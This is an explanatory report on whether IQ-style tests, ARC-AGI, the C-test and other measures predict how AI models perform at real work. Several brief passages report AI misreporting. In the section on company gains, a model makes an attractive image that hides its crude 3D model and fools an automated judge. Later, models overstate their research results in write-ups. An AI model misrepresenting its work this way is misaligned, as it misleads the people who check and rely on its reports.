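### What questionnaires say about behaviour

Researchers have compared models' scores on some other human tests with the models' behavior outside those tests. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 language models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then ordinary requests that might reveal the same attitudes.

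The sexism questionnaire measures how far someone agrees with statements such as that women seek power by controlling men. For comparison, Jung and colleagues had the models write reference letters for male and female candidates, then counted words that fit gender stereotypes. The comparison task for racism was recommending neighbourhoods to people moving to large American cities. The requests differed only in the person's race, and the researchers checked whether the models sent white people to better-off areas. The task for morality was advising people on dilemmas, such as whether to stand up to someone in authority.

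Among people, scores on questionnaires about sexism and racism are related to behaviour. Among the models, the correlations between scores and behaviour were weakly positive or negative. Some of the models that wrote the most stereotyped letters or gave the most unequal housing advice had the lowest scores for sexism or racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with praise for their warmth. Within a family of models, the larger ones tended to score lower for racism but show more of it in their housing advice.

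Models that scored high for sexism on the questionnaires also tended to score high for racism, much as people do, with a correlation of 0.47. Yet the scores did not predict behaviour. This matters for the general factor found among AI benchmarks because it shows that models' test scores can correlate much as people's do without predicting anything outside the tests.

The measures of behaviour may explain some of the failure. Jung and colleagues used only one task for each attitude, and a letter that calls a woman warm is not necessarily sexist. Direct questions about women or race may also trigger a model's training to avoid offensive answers, while a request for a reference letter does not. That would explain the result well, and it would mean that the questionnaires measure this training more than the model's usual behaviour.

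Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach a much more positive conclusion in *AI Psychometrics*. They used the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory that people adopt a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. They gave GPT-3.5, a version of GPT-4 and two Llama models 13 statements about Amazon's product recommendations, 500 times each, and gave the same statements to 248 people. The statements covered usefulness, ease of use and the intention to buy from Amazon again. They report that the models' answers generally met the usual criteria for validity, including predictive validity.

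In this study, predictive validity means that answers to one part of the questionnaire predicted answers to another. Answers about usefulness and ease of use together explained 44 per cent of the variance in intention to buy for the GPT-4 model, 18 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 60 per cent for people. The models made no purchases, so the study does not test whether the answers predict behaviour.

The method also made some agreement between answers likely. To get varied responses, Li and colleagues chose a random answer to a random first statement, then had the model answer each further statement with its earlier answers in view. A model that merely produces answers consistent with its earlier ones would give correlated answers this way. The models' answers also did not closely follow the human pattern. Ease of use had about three times as much influence as usefulness on people's intention to buy,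 but usefulness had more influence than ease of use in all four models.

Neither study provides much direct evidence about IQ tests. On an attitude scale, test takers describe themselves, and a model can describe itself as fair without being fair. A matrix puzzle requires test takers to solve a problem, so a correct answer is at least evidence of skill at that puzzle. The doubt about ability tests is whether this skill extends to other work. Still, Jung and colleagues' result shows that a test with a long record of predicting human behaviour can fail to predict how models behave.

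### What a company gains

An organisation may gain much less than a model's abilities suggest, because somebody has to decide what to ask for, check the result and put it to use. Suppose a job takes a person T hours. The company first lets an AI try, spends c hours checking the result, and does the job by hand if the result is unacceptable. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the expected time is

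c + (1 − p) × T

which is less than T only if c is less than p × T. The average project on the Remote Labor Index took about 25 hours. With Fable 5's success rate of 15.8 per cent, the company saves time only if checking takes less than about four hours. With Fable 5.2's 41.3 per cent, it can spend up to ten. (The calculation treats a failed attempt as worthless. In practice a person can often repair one.)

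It is hard to get one AI to check another's work reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models, but the judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.25 per cent. In the bathroom job, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge could notice only by opening the file.

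Experiments with programmers measure the gain more directly. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a trial with 16 experienced developers working on software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to save them time, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

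Those tools date from early 2025. When METR repeated the trial with newer ones, the results suggested that AI made developers faster, but METR did not trust the estimate. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they stayed out of the study or held back the tasks on which AI would have helped them most. This probably made the measured gain smaller than the real one.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving every participant an AI model and varying which one. In this pilot, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Fable 5 also scores 7.5 points higher than Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's index. This is a single comparison on a single task, but the higher-scoring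 model did make people more productive.

Speeding up one task does not raise a company's output by as much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads did not increase as much as coding activity either.

This could happen because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose it takes up a share s of that work, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. Releases then become 1 / (1 − s + s/2.8) times as frequent. This factor is 1.3 when s is about 0.36, so a team that spends a little over a third of its time writing code would see roughly the reported increase, even with an AI that codes very well. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes that people who use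 AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task, which limits the gain in the same way.

No test of a model could predict these outcomes by itself, because they depend on how a company organises its work. A model with the same IQ score could produce a large gain at one firm and none at another. Flaws in the tests therefore explain at most part of the weak relation between AI's test scores and its economic effects.

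### Famous proofs and a failed invention

An IQ score can also greatly understate what an AI system can do. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, according to The Decoder. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The solution proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In December, Anthropic published a five-page paper in which Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, which had also been open for decades.

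About 67 million people worldwide have an IQ of 136 or more, and hardly any of them could prove one of these theorems. Someone who knew only that the best models scored about 136 would not have predicted that AI would prove all three within a year.

*What AI scores while we can still keep score* tries to express AI achievements on the IQ scale using results from mathematics competitions. About one American in eight million gets a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On a normal curve, that rarity corresponds to an IQ of 177. AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026, so the article gives them a "Math IQ" of at least 177.

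This figure shows how rare the achievement is, but it does not measure intelligence, because most people never train for the Olympiad and many of them might do well if they did. It also covers only mathematics. If a model were given scores of 177 for mathematics and 136 for matrix puzzles, neither score would show how well it designs a bathroom.

Scale explains part of the difference between an IQ score and the proofs. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, which equals about a century of nonstop work by one agent. An IQ test measures one test taker working alone for a short time. A company can also run thousands of copies of a model and keep only the best result, and in mathematics a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Some of the models behind these proofs were internal and had no published IQ score.

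Inventing something is harder when testing an idea costs more. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) asked models to find a new method for training AI. Human researchers had recently invented a good one, which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

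GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 have the two highest reported scores on Tracking AI's Offline Test, 136 and 130. They can solve nearly every matrix puzzle, yet they made almost no progress on the open-ended research problem of inventing a training method. This does not put them below people with those IQs, most of whom would also fail at it. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, much as GPT-6 Astra did when it mistook its own error for a discovery.

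### Do newer models get better at everything?

AI models' scores on IQ tests and their performance on paid work have both risen a great deal since 2024. This is the best argument for taking the scores seriously. If the same improvements to models raise both, a higher score is a sign of a more useful model, whatever the test measures.

There is good evidence that AI's improvement is broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgements by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks from an official American list of occupations. They found a great deal of gradual improvement across many tasks and little sign of sudden jumps on a few tasks at a time. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers the newest models almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but not at most whole jobs,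 because those also involve other people and the physical world.

Because models have improved broadly over time, an IQ score is a reasonable guide to a model's generation. A model that scores 85 on the public test most likely dates from early 2024, and one that scores 147 will almost certainly do better work. But the release date gives the same information without a test. Companies usually have to choose between models released within a few months of each other, and there is no evidence yet that IQ scores help with that choice.

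The tests are also becoming too easy to measure further improvement. GPT-5.6 reached the highest possible score on the Offline Test in July 2026, when the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was about 16 per cent. By November that rate was 41 per cent, and the Offline Test could not have measured any of the improvement.

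## Whether tests built for machines do better

By July 2026 GPT-5.6 could solve every puzzle on Tracking AI's Offline Test. Perhaps people are giving machines the wrong test. Psychologists wrote IQ tests for people, and Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop separate tests for AI systems. Replacing the puzzles won't help much unless the new tests can predict how a system performs on tasks unlike those in the test. If they could, the problem with AI models' IQ scores would be the human tests, and measuring machine intelligence would still be possible.

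### Difficulty without a norming sample

In 1998 the computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test, which works out how hard a question is without asking anyone to take the test. Its questions are letter series to continue, as in some IQ tests. The difficulty of a series x depends on the programs that could generate it, through a formula by the mathematician Leonid Levin:

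Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p)

Here p is any program that produces the series, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and τ(p) is the number of steps it takes to run. If the best program is 12 bits long and takes 8 steps, the difficulty is 12 + log₂ 8 = 15. Counting the running time makes the formula usable because it limits how long each program has to be tried. Someone who has found a program with a total of 15 can give up on any 5-bit program after 1,024 steps, because its total would then exceed 15.

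The C-test also excludes series with more than one reasonable continuation. *Artificiality's First Exam*, a 2026 paper by Hernández-Orallo, gives the example a, b, b, c, c. If the rule is one a, two b's, three c's and so on, the next letter is c. If the rule is one a and then every letter twice, it is d. Both rules are about equally simple, so the series can't be used as a question. Excluding such series partly answers the complaint that series tests reward whatever people find natural.

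A test taker's score adds up the results at each level of difficulty, as Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, sets out:

I(π) = Σ hᵉ × (share of series of difficulty h that π continues correctly)

The sum runs over all levels h, and π is the test taker. The exponent e sets the extra credit for hard questions. Every level counts equally when e = 0, and level 10 counts ten times as much as level 1 when e = 1.

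In early trials of the C-test, people solved fewer letter series as the calculated difficulty rose, and those with higher IQs did better. But Sanghi's Perl program, which used a short list of rules, slightly outscored people on the test. The questions are all letter series, however precisely their difficulty is calculated, so a program that can continue them needs no other ability. The correlation with IQ was found in people and didn't extend to the program.

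*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) adds that the C-test is static. The test taker never does anything that changes the next question.

### A sum over every environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter propose a definition that covers almost any task. They picture an agent that acts in an environment, observes what happens and receives rewards, much like the player of a game. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of its rewards:

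Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is an environment, and the sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

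Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, because it has infinitely many terms and no general method can calculate even one weight. Each weight depends on the length of the shortest program for an environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can approach the true value without anyone being able to confirm that it has reached it. A practical version, like the approximation they developed, has to use a limited number of environments and a limited time in each.

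The weights are a more serious problem than the computing. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts as much as 1,024 environments that take 20 bits, so a few very simple environments dominate the total. An environment's simplicity also depends on the programming language used to describe it. In a language with a built-in instruction for chess, chess would be among the simplest environments, and a chess engine would score very well. Hernández-Orallo concluded in a 2014 note that the formula can turn into virtually any measure of performance, depending on the language.

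Hernández-Orallo also objects that a complicated environment can be easy. For example, a game might have a thousand rules but one button that always wins. This problem doesn't arise in the C-test, where the program that generates a series is also its solution, so a more complex series is also more difficult.

Legg and Hutter defend their weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this defense. Occam's razor concerns what to believe given the evidence, so it gives a law firm no reason to care most about how a model behaves in the environments that take the fewest bits to describe.

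### One test for people, animals and programs

Other researchers have tried to build a test for any kind of test taker. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) call the wider project universal psychometrics. The task stays the same for everyone, and only the interface changes. The physicist Stephen Hawking could not speak, so an oral test without special equipment would have badly understated his intelligence. A fair interface must not add or hide information about the task. By that rule, Lott's written descriptions of the Mensa puzzles are questionable.

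Researchers gave a prototype test to people and to some classical learning programs, using the same exercises with an interface suited to each. People did not clearly outperform the programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo list possible reasons: the patterns were simple, the exercises did not adapt to the test taker, and the test involved no other agents. They conclude that the prototype could still count as a universal test but did not measure intelligence properly.

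Their conclusion is reasonable, though it relies on something outside the theory. They rejected the test's result because it contradicted what they knew, that people are more capable than those programs. Even with a formal definition, they still had to check the test against performance elsewhere.

### The C-test returns

The 2026 C-test revives the old idea but replaces the bare programming language with a language model. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) uses series that mix knowledge with reasoning. One begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, the first letters of the chemical elements in order. Another lists countries clockwise around the Mediterranean, starting with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro. A model taking the test has to give the next five terms without a mistake.

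To rate a series, a program searches for the hint with the fewest bits that lets a small model continue the series correctly. A hint takes few bits if the small model assigns it a high probability, and the count is zero if the model needs no hint. The rating also includes the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the small model processes. The examiner can therefore rate a series that no existing model has solved, which the makers of the Offline Test could not do when GPT-5.6 reached the top.

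Of 151 series, 51 passed all the checks with the main reference model, and twelve language models took them. Fewer models solved the series with higher ratings (rank correlation −0.79). A cruder measure, the improbability of the visible part of the series under the small model, did nearly as well, with a correlation of −0.68 with success. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated success rate falls below one in three at a rating of about 190 bits, and the hardest series is rated 380. The scale extends well above the level of today's models, although few series so far have ratings that high.

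For ten of the models, Hernández-Orallo could compare ability on the new test with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found a correlation of 0.76. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns results outside the test. With only ten models, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.94. The models also range from small, cheap ones to some of the strongest available, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Since the index is built from benchmarks, the new C-test probably tracks how models do on other tests, but nobody has compared it with how they do at work.

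### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills it doesn't yet have. Skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can obtain almost any level of skill at one task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. By Chollet's standard, S.F.'s digit span is less impressive than it looks, because it took long practice to build.

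The ARC-AGI tests put the idea into practice. The first two versions consist of grid puzzles like those of DRE-Bench, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only basic notions such as what an object is.

The third version consists of small games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number people needed when they first saw the game. A system that finishes every level can still lose points for taking unnecessary actions.

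| Version | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 17% (winner of the 2020 competition) | 88% (an OpenAI model, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (best models, May 2025) | 91.25% (competition winner, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.51% (best model, March 2026) | 81.2% standard set-up, 100% with fuller memory (December 2026) |

The early figures for the first two versions come from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The 88 per cent figure comes from *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which notes that the model had a practically unlimited computing budget. The latest figures come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

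People's supposed score of 100 per cent on all three describes them as a group, and a typical individual could score much lower. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the hidden puzzles of the first version and solved all of them between them, while 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64 per cent on a public set. For the second version, it reports that the developers kept a puzzle if at least two of the roughly nine or ten people who tried it solved it within two attempts.

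### Why the first versions fell

Scores seem to have risen this fast both because AI systems became better at unfamiliar problems and because developers became better at building systems for ARC-AGI specifically.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* reports that competitors ran about 10,000 evaluations on the first version of ARC over four years, and that ARC's creators suspect the entries had adapted to its particular puzzles. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to the two ARC competitions in 2026. One model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard of the second version, far more than the best general-purpose models scored in May 2025. A model that small is unlikely to be able to draft a contract. Its score, like the results of LaMa, the network that learned from photographs of natural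 scenes, suggests that a system may be able to solve a test of abstract reasoning with little general ability.

Results on the third version, ARC-AGI-3, are harder to attribute to practice. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, describes how the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The model could not have looked up these games, because the foundation does not publish that set.

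GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 per cent when it also kept its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. The gap was larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in December, which scored 49.8 and 97.5 per cent. The standard set-up is useful for comparison because it treats all companies' models alike, but a company using an agent would normally let it keep its reasoning.

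Zeng and colleagues raised scores without changing the models. They had Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. They ran Opus 4.8 first, used Fable 5 to rerun the games on which Opus scored below 80, and kept the better result. The score on the public games rose to about 99 per cent, when the best official result on the hidden games was 7.78. The models still had to discover the rules of every game, but people had supplied the general method, somewhat as Sanghi did for the Perl program.

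The test also measures only part of what Chollet proposed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning, but a count of actions leaves out the computing a model does between moves and the training it had before the game. A person who has played thousands of video games will also need fewer moves on a new one than someone who has never seen a screen. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) estimates that models came close to people on the first version of the test with about 20 to 40 times the human effort, after training that outsiders can't inspect.

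### Does ARC-AGI predict anything else?

A low score on ARC-AGI-3 did not mean that a model was weak elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78 per cent in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it had by then solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Much of the low score came from the set-up, since the model's score tripled when OpenAI enabled two settings that let it retain its reasoning and condense long histories.

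A high score also doesn't mean that a model is ready for a job. GPT-6.2 Astra got 100 per cent with the fuller memory but did not meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. GPT-6 Astra got 99.9 per cent but completed about a fifth of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard.

Scores might still rank models correctly. In the standard set-up, Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 per cent to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7, and it also completed about twice as many freelance projects. But this is a single pair of models, and Fable 5.2 is the newer one, so release date would have predicted both results. With the fuller memory, GPT-6 Astra already scored 99.9 per cent, which left Fable 5.2 almost no room to score higher.

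Faisal reports that the organisers see the same abilities, such as planning and exploration, in the year's famous mathematical proofs. They may be right, but they made the connection after the proofs had appeared. A forecast made beforehand from ARC scores would be better evidence, but a forecast based on GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.78 per cent would have been a bad one.

ARC Prize says that the series measures the gap between current AI and general intelligence, and that each version must advance as AI does. This leaves the series open to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's old objection that such a test is an elaborate CAPTCHA. A perfect score may mean only that the latest tasks are out of date. The foundation is preparing a fourth version, for early 2027, about inventing new ideas. That at least targets a weakness that Epoch AI's experiment on inventing a training method exposed.

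### Human categories as a checklist

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines a generally intelligent AI as one that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which grew out of Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence and many factor analyses of human test scores. The paper scores AI systems from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 per cent means general intelligence.

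Their approach avoids one of the main faults of an IQ score because it tests abilities that examiners take for granted in people, such as storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that systems from 2024 and 2025 have jagged profiles on this kind of assessment. They are very proficient in areas that depend on knowledge but have critical deficits in basic functions, notably long-term memory.

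Here too, a single percentage hides a system's strengths and weaknesses. Suppose a score averages ten abilities equally. A system that is perfect at nine of them but can't form lasting memories gets 90 per cent, and so does one that is slightly below the adult level at all ten. The second system could probably hold down many jobs, but somebody would have to brief the first again every morning.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises two further objections. First, the definition leaves out autonomous action and doesn't settle whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted. Second, although the theory of human abilities is independent of AI, Hendrycks and colleagues chose how to adapt the tests and weight the results, and those choices partly determine the percentage.

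The human categories may also be wrong for language models, since they fitted the models' results poorly in studies by Ilić and Gignac and by Hou and colleagues. A checklist of human abilities can still show what a system lacks compared with a person. Using it to predict how well a system will perform at work requires evidence that, for example, a model's fluid reasoning score carries over to tasks that call for fluid reasoning in people. The definition offered by Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't supply that evidence.

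### Rating the task as well as the model

The approach that comes closest to forecasting performance describes the tasks as well as the AI systems. Zhou and colleagues present this approach, which they call ADeLe, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). It has 18 scales for what a task demands, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of social science, and knowing what one doesn't know. A language model reads each question and rates it from 0 to 5 on each scale, according to *Scales++* (2025), which uses these scales to pick small but informative sets of test questions.

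On ADeLe's scales, a question about whether a lease clause is enforceable might rate 4 for verbal comprehension, 4 for knowledge of social science and 0 for spatial reasoning. If model A usually succeeds up to level 4 on the first two scales but only up to level 1 on spatial reasoning, and model B manages level 3 on all three, ADeLe would predict that A will do better on the lease question and B on a question about a floor plan, whereas a single IQ score could only favour the same model for both.

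Zhou and colleagues then train a separate program, which they call an assessor, to predict from the ratings whether a given model will answer a given question correctly. They test it on questions it has not seen. None of the other tests here produces such predictions. Legg and Hutter's formula and ARC each give a single score, which does not show which future tasks a system will fail.

Such forecasts have to be more accurate than predicting success every time. If a model answers 85 per cent of questions correctly, that guess will be right 85 per cent of the time without any theory of ability. A useful assessor has to identify which questions the model will get wrong.

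The questions also come from existing benchmarks, so a successful forecast shows only that the scales work for new questions similar to those already in use. Real work makes demands that the scales do not clearly cover, such as keeping track of a client's decisions for a month or noticing that one's own experiment has failed. Researchers could measure how much this matters by rating the Remote Labor Index projects on these scales, predicting which ones each model will complete, and comparing the predictions with the evaluators' verdicts.
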